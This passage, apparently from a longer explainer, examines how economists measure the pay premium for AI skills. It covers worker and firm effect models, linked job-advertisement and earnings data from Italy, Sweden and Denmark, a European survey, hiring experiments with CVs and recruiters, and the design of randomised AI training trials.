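Average pay has fallen by 8.5%. Learning AI skills raises an analyst's pay by £3,000, or 8.3%, compared with not learning them, but the analyst still earns £1,000 less than before. A study of exposure to AI measures the fall in average pay, while a worker deciding whether to take a course needs to know the £3,000 gain.

The 8% to 9% is not a causal estimate of that gain. Workers choose which skills to list, and the more ambitious ones may list more. The starting wages are also partly Revelio's own estimates, based on the employer, job title, location, seniority and time at the firm. Two new recruits who match on all of these get the same estimated wage, even if only one has AI skills. The premium must therefore come largely from differences in job title and seniority. AI skills may have helped people get better jobs, or people in senior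 jobs may list more skills.

Exposure to ChatGPT clearly fails the second condition as an instrument for having AI skills, because ChatGPT also affects the pay of exposed workers who never learn to use it. Suppose exposure lowers log pay by 0.05 and raises the share of workers with AI skills by 2 percentage points. The formula then gives −0.05 / 0.02 = −2.5, which would mean, absurdly, that AI skills cut a person's pay by 92%. A suitable instrument, such as a lottery for places on an oversubscribed machine learning course, would change who has the skills without changing the jobs themselves.

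## Following workers across jobs and firms

Most workers who learn AI skills choose to do so, and many then change jobs. Records that follow people from one employer to the next let researchers compare a worker's pay with her earlier pay. If she was unusually able all along, her ability already affected her earlier pay, so it cannot explain the change.

### The worker and firm effects model

Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis designed their 1999 model, often called AKM, for records of this kind. Grasso and Tatsiramos (2025), in *Demand for Skills and Wage Inequality*, fitted a standard version to Italian social security data:

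log daily pay = worker effect + firm effect + effects of age and year + error

The model has no terms for individual skills, so the worker effect includes pay for any skill that someone had throughout the period, along with pay for ability and education.

When a worker moves from firm A to firm B, her worker effect drops out of the change in her pay:

change in log pay = firm B's effect − firm A's effect + changes with age and year + change in error

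The average pay change among many workers who move between two firms gives the difference between the two firm effects. The researcher can then subtract the firm effects from each person's pay to find the worker effects.

Researchers can compare pay at two firms that have never exchanged workers if other firms link them. If people who move from A to B gain 0.10 and people who move from B to C lose 0.04, firm C pays 0.06 more than firm A, even if nobody has moved between A and C. If no chain of movers connects two firms, researchers cannot tell whether one pays more or just employs more able people, so they keep only the largest group of connected firms. In the Italian data for 2014 to 2019, this group contained 93% of the workers but only 67% of the firms. An AI start-up would fall outside this group if it hired everyone straight from university and nobody had left yet.

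The model also assumes that workers' moves between firms are unrelated to the error term. Able workers can favor high-paying firms without violating this assumption, because the worker and firm effects account for that. But the estimates are biased if people leave after a bad year for bonuses, join a firm just as its pay surges, or move because the new employer suits them unusually well.

Researchers can partly test this assumption. If the model is right, people who move from B to A should lose about as much as people who move from A to B gain. If people moved mainly to find a better match, both groups would gain. Card, Heining and Kline developed tests of this kind using German data. Grasso and Tatsiramos report that results from six other countries, including Italy and the United States, broadly support the assumption. But AI specialists are too few to affect tests on a whole workforce,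 so the assumption could still fail for them.

A worker effect also cannot change over time. Suppose many people learn machine learning and then move to technology companies that pay them for it. Because their worker effects are fixed, the companies' estimated firm effects include some of the extra pay and are too high.

### Bias when few workers move

A firm effect based on only a few movers is imprecise. Suppose that true firm effects have a variance of 0.01, which means that a typical firm pays about 10% more or less than average. Each mover's pay change also includes luck, with a variance of 0.04. If we ignore errors in the effects of the other firms, the variance of the estimated firm effects is:

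4 movers per firm: 0.01 + 0.04 / 4 = 0.020

40 movers per firm: 0.01 + 0.04 / 40 = 0.011

With four movers per firm, the estimated variance of pay differences between firms is twice the true variance. Economists call this limited mobility bias. It also makes sorting, the tendency of able workers to join high-paying firms, look weaker than it is. If sampling error makes a firm's estimated effect 0.05 too high, the estimated effects of its workers come out about 0.05 too low, so high-paying firms seem to employ less able people than they do.

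The simplest remedy is to drop firms with few movers, but this removes many of the small employers that a study of AI may want to include. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten instead estimate the noise and subtract it. Their method predicts each observation from a model fitted without it, then uses the prediction errors to calculate how much of the variance is due to chance. In the example with four movers, it would subtract about 0.010 from 0.020. Other methods group firms with similar pay and estimate one effect per group, so that each estimate uses many movers. This works well only if the firms in a group also have similar pay policies.

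The bias affects variances and measures of sorting, but not averages. Comparing the average firm effect of several hundred AI employers with that of other firms requires no such correction, because the errors are as likely to be positive as negative. The margin of error still has to account for the noise.

### The same move with and without an AI job

In this invented example, two groups of workers move from firm A, where none of them used AI skills, to firm B. Those who take AI jobs gain 0.20 in log pay, and those who take other jobs gain 0.12.

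| Source of the gain | Move to an AI job | Move to another job |
|---|---|---|
| Firm B pays everyone more than firm A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| General pay growth | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AI skill | 0.05 | 0 |
| Other skills learned before the move | 0.02 | 0 |
| Unusually good match with the new job | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The difference between the two groups is 0.08. It excludes fixed differences in ability because we compare each worker with herself. It also excludes firm effects because both groups left the same firm and joined the same new firm. But a researcher who sees only the totals can't tell that 0.03 of the difference is unrelated to the AI skill.

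Skill growth accounts for 0.02 of this. Before moving into AI jobs, the workers had learned statistics and begun to lead projects at firm A, but the firm had not yet raised their pay for it. A researcher can check whether their pay was growing faster than other workers' pay before the move. Flat pay does not rule out skill growth, though, because firm A may not have rewarded the new skills.

The last 0.01 is due to the match between the workers and Firm B. Firm B may have the kind of data that these workers know how to analyse, and they would earn less in an AI job elsewhere. One check is to look at people who leave AI jobs for other work. If AI jobs pay more because of the skill, these people should lose pay. If their pay rises too, as it does for people who move into AI jobs, moves to better matches probably explain much of the pay growth in both directions.

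If the workers already used the AI skill at firm A and were paid for it, their pay includes the 0.05 both before and after the move. The difference between the groups then falls to 0.03, even though the skill is still worth 0.05. A researcher therefore needs to know which skills workers used in the old job as well as the new one.

The 0.08 also excludes the 0.10 that everyone gains by joining firm B. Firm B may have hired some workers only because of their AI skill, and for them the 0.10 is part of the skill's full effect on pay.

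Few people make exactly the same move, so researchers add a variable for AI jobs to the AKM equation and combine all moves in one regression. The coefficient on that variable depends on people who switch between AI jobs and other jobs.

### Adding skill requirements to pay records

Tax and social security records usually contain employers and earnings but not skills, and job advertisements can fill this gap. The most direct method links each advertisement to the person hired. Ziegler (2021), in *Skill Demand and Wages*, used more than 1.5 million advertisements from the Austrian public employment service and linked some of them to employment records of the people who got the jobs. Austrian employers must state the minimum pay for a vacancy, so few advertisements lack wage data. The linked starting wages help because a stated minimum can be well below what a sought-after specialist receives.

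In the published version, Ziegler (2024) finds that jobs with more skill requirements pay more, even after controlling for detailed job characteristics. This result covers skills in general and doesn't give a separate premium for AI skills. Linking an advertisement to a starting wage also doesn't remove the worker effect, because employers may hire abler people for jobs with long skill lists. Removing that effect requires data on the person's earlier pay as well.

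Where advertisements don't name the employer, researchers can link them to groups of workers instead. Storm and colleagues did this for AI skills in Germany. Grasso and Tatsiramos used the same approach in Italy to study cognitive skills, such as problem solving, and social skills, such as teamwork. They divided the Italian labour market into about 15,000 combinations of province, sector and broad occupation. For each one, they calculated the average worker effect, the average firm effect and the share of advertisements that asked for each skill or for both. They used 4.6 million advertisements and controlled for other skills, required education and experience, and the make-up of the workforce.

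The table shows what their estimates imply if 10% of a market's advertisements switch from listing neither skill to listing one or both.

| What the 10% of advertisements now ask for | Difference in worker effects | Difference in firm effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive skills only | −0.3 log points | +0.7 log points |
| Social skills only | +0.1 log points (indistinguishable from zero) | +0.4 log points |
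| Both | +1.2 log points | +0.4 log points |

About three-quarters of the higher pay in markets where employers want both skills therefore comes from worker effects. Where employers want only one, it comes mostly from firm effects. Grasso and Tatsiramos suggest that versatile people are valuable to many employers, while high-paying firms have complex organisations that depend on specialists. They could not test this explanation directly.

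They also stress that demand for both skills in the same job goes with lower firm effects. Firm effects are lower than in markets where employers want the two skills in separate jobs, but slightly higher than in markets where employers want neither, as the table shows.

The Italian results suggest caution in interpreting wage premiums for skill bundles that include AI. When jobs with a certain bundle pay more, much of the difference may be pay that the workers would also earn in other jobs. Some of that could be a return to the bundle itself, but the worker effect also includes education and ability, which the Italian pay records don't measure. The data are also averages for whole markets, so the people with high worker effects may not be the ones who have both skills.

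### AI programmers in 29 European countries

Researchers can use surveys to ask workers directly whether they use AI skills. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) uses a survey of 46,213 employees in the European Union, Norway and Iceland, carried out in spring 2021 by Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training. Respondents reported whether they had written code in the past month and, if so, whether their programs used AI methods such as machine learning. The paper counts those who did both as AI programmers, so its measure covers AI developer skills and leaves out people who only use AI tools.

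Pouliakas and colleagues limited the analysis to workers with at least an upper secondary education and compared after-tax hourly pay. Each row of the table adds controls to those in the row above. The first two columns of figures compare programmers with people who do not write code.

| Controls | AI programmers | Other programmers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, age, sex and education | 21.6 log points | 13.9 log points | 7.7 log points |
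| Time with the employer | 21.0 | 13.2 | 7.8 |
| Occupation and industry | 18.6 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Complexity and skill requirements of the job | 13.9 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Performance pay (online respondents only) | 11.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Pouliakas and colleagues report that AI programmers earned about 4% to 8% more than other programmers. They prefer the estimates in the first two rows because a worker's job may itself be a result of their AI skill. The smallest estimate, a difference of 4.3 log points, could be due to chance, since the 11.0 log points for AI programmers alone has a margin of error of about 4 log points.

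About 72% of AI programmers received performance pay, such as bonuses, commission or shares, compared with 45% of other programmers and 26% of people who did not write code. Pouliakas and colleagues estimate that performance pay accounts for about 15% of AI programmers' extra pay. Job advertisements may leave out much of this performance pay.

### What a wage decomposition can explain

Pouliakas and colleagues also used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides the pay gap between two groups into an explained and an unexplained part. As in Gelbach's method, each characteristic explains the difference between the groups multiplied by what the characteristic is worth:

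gap in log pay = sum of (difference in characteristic × its return) + unexplained part

The unexplained part covers differences in what the groups earn for the same characteristics, as well as everything the survey did not record.

The decomposition compares AI programmers with all other workers with at least an upper secondary education, not just other programmers. In the version with the most controls, the gap is 23.4 log points, and the controls explain 13.4 of them. The job's skill requirements account for 4.2 points, performance pay for 3.4 and education for 2.0. AI programmers have spent less time with their employers, which reduces the gap by 1.4 points.

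The remaining 10.0 log points combine any return to AI skills with firm effects and hidden ability, because the survey does not identify employers or follow people over time. They also include pay for programming itself, because most people in the comparison group do not write code.

The regression can also leave a part unexplained because it assumes the same straight-line relationships for people who are very different. A method by Hugo Ñopo avoids this assumption by comparing AI programmers only with people who have similar characteristics. With the same controls, it leaves 10.2 log points unexplained, so the assumption makes little difference here.

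### Who counted as an AI programmer

By the survey's definition, 7.9% of the workforce were AI programmers in 2021, or about half of everyone who wrote code, which is hard to believe. Pouliakas and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.34% for the AI workforce in OECD countries, though under a different definition. Only 1.5% of people interviewed by telephone for the survey qualified, so the high share comes mainly from the online questionnaire. Pouliakas and colleagues consider 7.9% an upper bound and suggest that programmers are more willing to answer surveys online.

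Some people may also have misunderstood the questions. Pouliakas and colleagues excluded 401 less educated people who had claimed to program with AI, partly because most of them worked in shops, trades or elementary jobs such as cleaning. But the same problem seems to remain in the main sample, where 9% of the AI programmers worked in service and sales, 6% in elementary occupations and 5% as machine operators. Only 12% of them worked in information and communication, compared with 19% of other programmers.

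Wrongly counting ordinary workers as AI programmers would normally shrink the premium. The distribution of pay fits this explanation. The lowest-paid quarter of AI programmers earned up to €8.08 an hour, about the same as the lowest-paid quarter of other programmers, while the highest-paid quarter earned at least €20.33, compared with €18.48 for other programmers. Such misclassification would also explain why controlling for occupation and industry slightly raises the premium. It may have inflated the figure for performance pay, if some of the supposed AI programmers were salespeople on commission.

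### Swedish advertisements and the people hired

Hellsten (2025), in *Essays on Automation and Work*, applied the direct method to AI skills by linking advertisements from the Swedish public employment service to the people hired between 2014 and 2020. The advertisements do not identify the recruit, so Hellsten matched them to new employees in the same firm, municipality and occupation who started within five months. When an advertisement fitted only one recruit, Hellsten treated that pair as final and removed it, which often made further pairs clear. Recruits who still fitted several advertisements counted as AI hires if at least half of them listed AI skills.

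This produced 88,440 matched recruits at private firms (about 6% of all hires), including 2,045 AI hires. The share is probably low in part because only 17% of Swedish recruits say they found their job through an advertisement. Hellsten compared the recruits' earnings in the first full year after they were hired.

| Controls | AI earnings premium |
|---|---|
| Personal characteristics, including education and experience | 19.9 log points (22%) |
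| Occupation as well | 4.8 log points (5%) |
| Industry as well | 3.8 log points (4%) |
| Firm as well | 0.5 log points (indistinguishable from zero) |

With firm fixed effects, the margin of error is about 2.5 log points, so the data are hard to reconcile with an average premium above 3% within firms. The results are similar when the sample includes only recruits who matched a single advertisement. Matching errors could still hide a small premium, since some workers counted as AI hires may have filled other vacancies.

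Hellsten then fitted the AKM model to all employees in Sweden, not just the new recruits, to check whether AI hires simply worked for better-paying firms. Firms that hired at least one person for AI skills had firm effects about 11% higher than firms of similar size, industry and mix of occupations. This supports firm pay as an explanation for the premium, although the data contain yearly earnings but not hours, so firms whose staff work longer hours also appear to pay more.

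The premium differs by type of AI skill. Hellsten separated advanced developers from "users" with less complex AI skills, and found that developers earned about 8% more even after controlling for the firm. Koll and colleagues also found a higher premium for developer skills than for user skills in American job advertisements. The Swedish "users" in Hellsten's study did not use chatbots, because the data end before ChatGPT and the skill list covers only specialised methods and software.

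The premium also changed over time. Before 2017, AI hires earned no more than other recruits in the same occupation. Afterwards, when demand for AI skills had grown sharply, they earned 7.3 log points more. Within the same firm, the later premium was 1.6 log points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rising demand may therefore have benefited AI workers mainly at firms that paid well anyway.

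### Did the Swedish recruits gain from moving?

A comparison of earnings after the move still includes the worker effect, so Hellsten also compared each recruit's earnings growth between the old job and the new one. People who moved into AI jobs did not gain measurably more than other people who changed jobs. In the regression that controls for occupation, the difference was 1.6 log points, with a margin of error of about 5.

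Hellsten concludes that AI hires had already earned more in their previous jobs and that firms did not compete for them with higher pay. The first conclusion fits the data well, but the second is too strong because the estimate is imprecise and does not rule out an extra gain of 5%. Many of the recruits may also have used AI skills in their previous jobs, in which case the return to the skill cancels out, as in the example of firms A and B.

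The result also depends on the method. When Hellsten controlled for previous earnings instead of subtracting them, AI hires had a statistically significant advantage. This is a weaker adjustment for ability, because a single year of earnings also reflects luck, so some of that advantage may come from the worker effect. Even so, the two results leave open whether moving into an AI job raised pay.

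Hellsten also looked for signs that AI skills were scarce. Job advertisements that asked for AI skills were as likely as others to lead to a hire, and were filled as quickly. Yet Swedish firms report in surveys that they struggle to find people with AI skills. Some firms may have given up on recruiting before advertising, and collective bargaining may have limited the wages others could offer.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

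*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses earnings records from before and after AI chatbots appeared. With Statistics Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, marketing, teaching and office work. About 25,000 people responded in each of two rounds, at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the responses to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024.

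Within occupations, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users without encouragement. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more than that same group. Both figures control for age, sex and experience. But the users had already earned more before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots cannot have caused the gap. This kind of selection could also explain part of the similar premium that Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín found for American workers who listed generative AI skills.

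Humlum and Vestergaard then compared the change in users' earnings since November 2022 with the change for non-users. They found no effect, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out one larger than 2%. They also found no effect for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. When asked, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Chatbot users changed occupations more often after ChatGPT's release, especially to become IT support specialists or office clerks. By December 2024, they worked more hours in their newest occupation than non-users did, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. Earnings grew 12 percentage points more for users who switched than for other employed people. People often change occupations for better pay, so this difference does not measure how much chatbots raised earnings. About 3 of the 12 points came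 from moving into better-paid occupations. If chatbots helped people make these moves, the gain would count toward their full effect on earnings, but so few people switched that average earnings did not change.

### Why using a chatbot is not a scarce skill

The Danish study estimates the effect of using chatbots, whereas the AI wage premium is meant to measure what employers pay for skill with AI. A worker counts as a user whether she asks a chatbot to improve an e-mail once a month or relies on one throughout her working day. The survey records how often people use chatbots and what benefits they notice, but does not test how well they use them.

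Employers will pay much extra for a skill only if it is also hard to replace. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had used one for work. Where employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had. An employer has little reason to pay a chatbot user more if almost any colleague could quickly start using the same tool. Machine learning takes much longer to learn, so it could earn a high premium even if chatbot use earns none.

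A positive result would have been ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose chatbots made marketing staff 5% more productive and their pay rose by 5%. Employers could be paying for skill with the tool, or for existing marketing skills that the tool has made more valuable. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare people who have the same tool but differ in their ability to use it.

The Danish results therefore provide little evidence about pay for AI developers, and they apply to AI user skills only to the extent that ordinary chatbot use requires them. They also cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release. Most of the workers negotiated pay with their employers once a year, so they had had few opportunities for raises, and the chatbots of 2024 were much less capable than today's AI agents.

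## Randomising AI skills on job applications

Records that follow workers from job to job still leave open why some people learned an AI skill and others did not. In an experiment on job applications, the researcher decides who has the skill, at least on paper. She writes a CV, makes a second version that adds machine learning, and draws lots to decide which version each employer receives. Economists call this a correspondence study when the applications go to real vacancies. The usual outcome is the callback rate, the share of applications that get a positive reply:

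effect of listing the skill = callback rate with it − callback rate without it

The two versions of the application differ only in the AI skills listed, so the two groups cannot differ in ability. Random assignment also spreads high-paying firms and demanding jobs evenly between the groups, apart from chance.

### What employers read into a skill

Randomly assigning AI skills to applications does not stop employers from using those skills to guess how able an applicant is. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, a qualification can raise pay even if it teaches nothing, as long as it costs able people less to get. Suppose employers would pay able workers £33,000 a year and others £30,000, but cannot tell them apart. An AI certificate costs able people the equivalent of £2,000 in fees, time and effort, and costs everyone else £4,000 because they take longer to pass. Over one year, the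 extra £3,000 in pay makes the certificate worthwhile only for able people. Employers are then right to pay more to applicants who have it, even though the course has made nobody more productive.

If the certificate costs everyone only £1,000, everyone gets one and it stops working as a signal to employers. Something similar may be happening to cover letters, since a well-tailored letter used to show that the applicant had made an effort. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies an AI tool that writes such letters on a freelancing site. Access to the tool made letters fit the job better and raised the callback rate by 0.38 percentage points from about 7.4%, though the paper describes the callback result as only suggestive.

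In the running example, the AI skill adds 0.05 to log pay, and employers seek better workers for AI jobs, which accounts for another 0.08. Suppose a researcher adds the skill to CVs at random and asks employers what salary they would offer. If employers believe that people with AI skills are more able by the usual amount, they will offer 0.13 more in log pay for the CVs that list the skill. Randomisation removes the real difference in ability between applicants with and without the skill, but employers still respond to the difference they expect.

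Correspondence studies don't observe salary offers because they end at the employer's first reply, before any interview, job offer or negotiation. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) question the use of callbacks to measure employers' interest, partly because an employer may not call an excellent applicant who seems likely to turn the job down. They also worry that fake CVs could make employers wary of real job seekers with similar CVs.

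### Applications to British employers in 2021

*The Elusive Returns to AI Skills* (Firpo, Niemann and Danilov, 2025) reports a correspondence study with 1,185 applications to British vacancies. The vacancies were for entry-level jobs in finance, human resources, marketing, engineering, IT and logistics that required at most a year of experience. Each employer received, at random, either a CV listing advanced AI qualifications or the same CV without them. None of the advertisements had explicitly asked for these qualifications. Across all applications, listing them made no statistically significant difference to interview invitations or to positive replies of any kind.

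How much this tells us depends on how small an effect the experiment could have detected. A common approximation is:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the callback rate without the AI qualifications and n is the number of applications in each group. The 2.8 gives the experiment an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

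Danilov, Firpo and Niemann (2021), in *Impact of AI Skills on Callback in Job Applications*, originally registered a smaller experiment, with 600 applications and an expected callback rate of 17%. They calculated that it could detect an effect of 9.4 percentage points. The final sample had about 592 applications in each group. Without AI qualifications, 7% of marketing applications led to an interview invitation. If that rate was typical of the other jobs, the approximation, which is slightly less exact than their formula, gives a smallest detectable effect of about 4 percentage points.

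The experiment therefore makes a large average benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a rise in the interview rate from 7% to 9%, an increase of over a quarter. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 5,100 applications. Researchers have run much bigger experiments on other questions. *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2021) used more than 83,000 applications and found that distinctively Black names reduced employer contact by 2.1 percentage points.

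Firpo and colleagues did find signs of a benefit in two kinds of jobs. The blog post *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026) gives the callback rates:

| Job and outcome | With AI qualifications | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, interview invitation | 16% | 7% | 0.075 |
| Marketing, any positive reply | 24% | 12% | 0.043 |
| Engineering, interview invitation | 10% | 4% | 0.163 |
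| Engineering, any positive reply | 20% | 8% | 0.024 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the qualifications had no effect. The blog post warns against reading much into these results, because a researcher who tests many groups will find some differences by chance. A strict correction for testing six job types would require a p-value below about 0.008, and none of the four results meets that threshold. But if the tests were independent and AI qualifications never mattered, two or more of the six would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 3% of the time. Engineering was also added later, as the registered plan covered only marketing, human resources, and finance and accounting. The gains justify a larger experiment in these two fields, but they are not yet a reason for a marketing graduate to pay for a course.

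Firpo and colleagues also surveyed more than 700 professionals with hiring experience to check whether employers might have overlooked the AI qualifications. The professionals noticed them, and thought that applicants who had them had better technical skills but weaker social skills. The CVs differed only in those few lines, so the professionals were treating the qualifications as a signal of both kinds of skill. The two impressions may have partly offset each other.

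### Four economics graduates

*Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024) found a much larger effect with real applicants. The applicants were four students of the same age, ethnicity and degree class at an English university. One man and one woman had taken a module on AI in business, with 12 lectures and eight computer seminars. The other man and woman had taken a business module that taught conventional data analysis. Between August and December 2022, Drydakis sent applications from either the two men or the two women to each of 1,338 firms, for a total of 2,676 applications.

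| Employer's response | Two men, 680 firms | Two women, 658 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Invited both | 181 | 190 |
| Invited only the student with the AI module | 188 | 141 |
| Invited only the student without it | 8 | 22 |

The students with the AI module received invitations from 52% of the firms, compared with 30% for the others. After controlling for occupation, firm size and the form of the application, Drydakis puts the difference at 22.7 percentage points. Most of the difference came from firms with more than 250 employees. At smaller firms, the AI module raised the invitation rate by about 11 points for the man and 6 for the woman. At large firms, both increases were about 36 points larger.

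Sending both applications to the same firm rules out differences between employers. But nobody assigned the AI module at random. The researcher matched four people, so any other difference between their applications would affect every comparison. Students with the AI module had a cover letter paragraph about applying machine learning to business cases, while the others had one about business planning and how firms make decisions. If the machine learning paragraph was more persuasive, sending the applications to more firms would not reveal this.

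Drydakis tested whether the control application was badly written by showing both versions to 85 human resources and business managers. They rated the two almost equally for knowledge of economics, business skills, analytical skills and overall quality, which makes a badly written control less likely. But if these managers represent the market, it is surprising that they rated the two versions almost equally overall when one gets 75% more interviews. A stronger design would randomly swap the paragraphs between fictitious applicants.

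Drydakis also reports, as the other main result, that the students with the AI module received invitations for jobs with about 10.5% higher advertised hourly pay. The advertised wage was available for 536 of the 1,101 invitations. Both students in a pair applied for the same job at the same advertised wage, so the difference reflects which applications led to invitations and is not a wage premium.

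In an invented example, four employers advertise jobs at £14, £14, £18 and £18 an hour. All four invite a student with an AI module to interview, but only the two offering £14 invite her classmate. The advertised wages average £16 across the first student's invitations and £14 across her classmate's. This 14% gap comes entirely from which employers invite each student, since none offers more money for AI skills.

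In Drydakis's data, 53% of the AI students' invitations came from vacancies that also invited their classmate. For average advertised pay to differ by 10.5%, the vacancies that invited only the AI student must have advertised roughly a quarter more than those that invited both. The result suggests that AI knowledge can lead to invitations for better-paid jobs, which would be part of the full effect of learning the skill. But Drydakis did not observe whether anyone received a job offer, or what they would have earned.

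### Recruiters choosing between invented candidates

In a third experiment, reported in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (revised March 2026), Stephany, Teutloff and Leone showed 1,725 recruiters pairs of invented candidates and asked which one they would invite to an interview. The job was software engineer, graphic designer or office assistant. The candidates varied in age, sex, education and AI skills. Some simply said they had AI skills, while others had a certificate from a university, a company or LinkedIn. The study received funding from Microsoft, which sells AI tools and has an interest in demand for AI skills.

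The paper lists three countries, but almost all the recruiters were in the United Kingdom (921) or the United States (729). Only 58 were in Germany, and 17 did not give a country. The Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *Hire AI*, mentions 1,800 recruiters, but the paper's figure of 1,725 matches its totals for the three jobs. Fifteen choices per recruiter would make 25,875 comparisons, but the paper reports 22,195.

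Listing AI skills raised the probability of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. When choosing between two otherwise similar candidates, recruiters picked the one with a company certificate in AI 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were indifferent. The effect was largest for software engineers, who were chosen about 60% of the time with self-reported skills and just over 70% with a LinkedIn certificate. Graphic designers who claimed AI skills without a certificate gained almost nothing. Among recruiters for design jobs who mentioned AI in their comments, 44% were negative about it, and some said they wanted designers who could work without it.

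AI skills also helped candidates who had other disadvantages. A software engineer of about 60 was chosen over a 32-year-old only 38% of the time without AI skills, but close to half the time with them. Certificates mattered little for most candidates, but a university certificate gave a clearer advantage to office assistants with less formal education.

Recruiters who used AI at least weekly favoured candidates with AI skills much more than recruiters who rarely used it did. The experiment randomised the candidates' skills but not the recruiters' use of AI, so this difference may also reflect the recruiters' industry or attitude to technology.

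A forced choice shows which candidate recruiters prefer but not by how much. If two candidates seemed otherwise identical, recruiters who valued AI skills at £100 a year would all choose the one who had them, and so would recruiters who valued them at £10,000. We therefore cannot infer the size of a salary premium from the gain of 8 to 15 points. We cannot convert the gain into a callback rate either, because real employers can reject both candidates or interview both.

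### Why the three experiments disagree

| | Firpo and colleagues | Drydakis | Stephany, Teutloff and Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 | August to December 2022 | Project from February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Who decided | Employers with real vacancies | Employers with real vacancies | Recruiters in a survey |
| Applicants | Invented | Four real students | Invented |
| AI skill | Advanced qualifications | University module | Self-reported skills or a certificate |
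| Effect on invitations | None detected | 22.7 percentage points | 8 to 15 percentage points |

The callback rates in the first two experiments were very different, so comparing the effects in percentage points may exaggerate the disagreement. The AI module multiplied invitations by 1.75. If AI qualifications had done the same for the applicants in Firpo and colleagues' experiment, a callback rate of 7% would have risen to about 12%. Their experiment would have had a roughly 85% probability of detecting that increase, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

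ChatGPT's release cannot account for most of the effect Drydakis found, because he had only about a month of applications left to send when it appeared. It could help explain why the recruiters in the latest study liked AI skills, since employers heard much more about AI after the release. Demand for AI skills may also have grown since 2021 for other reasons.

A plausible reason why the survey found a clear benefit and Firpo and colleagues did not is that the survey's recruiters made hypothetical choices. They could invite an applicant with fashionable skills without using a manager's time for an interview. Hypothetical choices can't explain why two experiments with real employers disagree. Researchers could measure the effect of hypothetical choices by sending the same CVs to real vacancies and to recruiters in a survey.

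The results also differ by occupation. Software engineers gained most in the survey, while Firpo and colleagues found no detectable benefit in IT. Drydakis sent 13% of his applications to marketing jobs and 10% to finance jobs, but did not estimate separate effects by occupation. Even in marketing, Firpo and colleagues found a gain of 9 points for interviews, less than half Drydakis's average. Firm size may matter more than occupation, because much of his effect came from large firms.

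AI skills were also more prominent in the survey. In one sample pair of CVs, the office assistant with AI skills mentions them in her summary, in her current job and in three of her five listed skills. The recruiter sees this short CV next to one that doesn't mention AI. The job descriptions also contained hints of AI, such as a request for office assistants with experience of modern software that enhances efficiency. A busy employer with 200 applications might not notice AI skills, or might not care about them if the advertisement never requested them. The professionals surveyed by Firpo and colleagues did notice the AI qualifications, but they too were answering a survey.

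The experiment by Firpo and colleagues is the most convincing of the three for entry-level jobs whose advertisements don't ask for AI skills, because it combines random assignment with real employers. Its main weakness is its age. Cao (2026) registered a new application experiment, *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, to run from February to August 2026, again with callbacks as the main outcome. No results seem to have appeared yet.

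### Randomly offering the training itself

To measure the effect of AI skills on pay, a researcher has to change people's skills, not just their CVs. The most direct way is to offer AI training by lottery and then follow everyone's earnings in tax or social security records. Because some winners will not finish the course and some losers will find another one, the researcher should compare all the winners with all the losers, whether or not they completed any training.

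Suppose 2,000 people apply for 1,000 free places on a machine learning course. The table shows three kinds of applicants and what they earn two years later.

| What the applicant does | Share of applicants | Earnings if offered a place | Earnings if not offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a course in any case | 10% | £36,000 | £36,000 |
| Completes one only if offered a place | 50% | £31,200 | £30,000 |
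| Does not complete one in any case | 40% | £28,000 | £28,000 |
| Average | | £30,400 | £29,800 |

A researcher cannot tell exactly who belongs in each row, but can see the averages and how many people in each group finish a course. These are enough to calculate two effects:

effect of the offer = £30,400 − £29,800 = £600

effect of completing the course = £600 / (0.60 − 0.10) = £1,200

The second calculation works as in the example of motor and travel insurers, so the £1,200, or 4% of what they would otherwise earn, applies only to people who complete a course because of the offer. A government that pays for places needs the £600 figure, because it also pays for offers that don't affect whether someone completes a course. The £1,200 is more relevant to someone who is sure to finish if she gets a place, as long as she resembles the people in the second row.

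Comparing people who completed a course with those who did not would overstate its effect on earnings. In the group with offers, those who completed a course earn £32,000 on average and the rest earn £28,000. This £4,000 gap is more than three times the true effect, because the people who finish would have earned more anyway.

The £1,200 would be too high if many people attended half the course, learned something useful and then dropped out. Their extra earnings would be part of the £600, but the formula would count those earnings as gains to the people who finished. The comparison between people who were offered the course and people who weren't would still be correct.

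Even a successful trial would not show why earnings rose. The course may teach a valuable skill, but its certificate may also make graduates look more able. To separate the two effects, the researcher could train two groups in the same way and give only one a certificate to show employers. A further group could take an equally long course without AI, to test whether coaching and contact with employers account for the gain. The researcher would also need data on hours, because annual earnings can rise when people work more.

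The trial would have to be large. If annual earnings have a standard deviation of £12,000, a trial with 1,000 people in each group can reliably detect an offer effect of about £1,500, far more than the £600 in the example. Detecting £600 would take about 12,500 people in total. If records of earnings before the course explain three-quarters of the variation in later earnings, about 3,100 are enough.

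An effect of this size is realistic. An analysis reported by the education news site Work Shift found that American job-training programmes raised earnings by an average of $800 a year. A few industry-specific programmes, the kind Katz and colleagues reviewed, raised them by $5,000 to $10,000.

### The nearest existing studies of AI training

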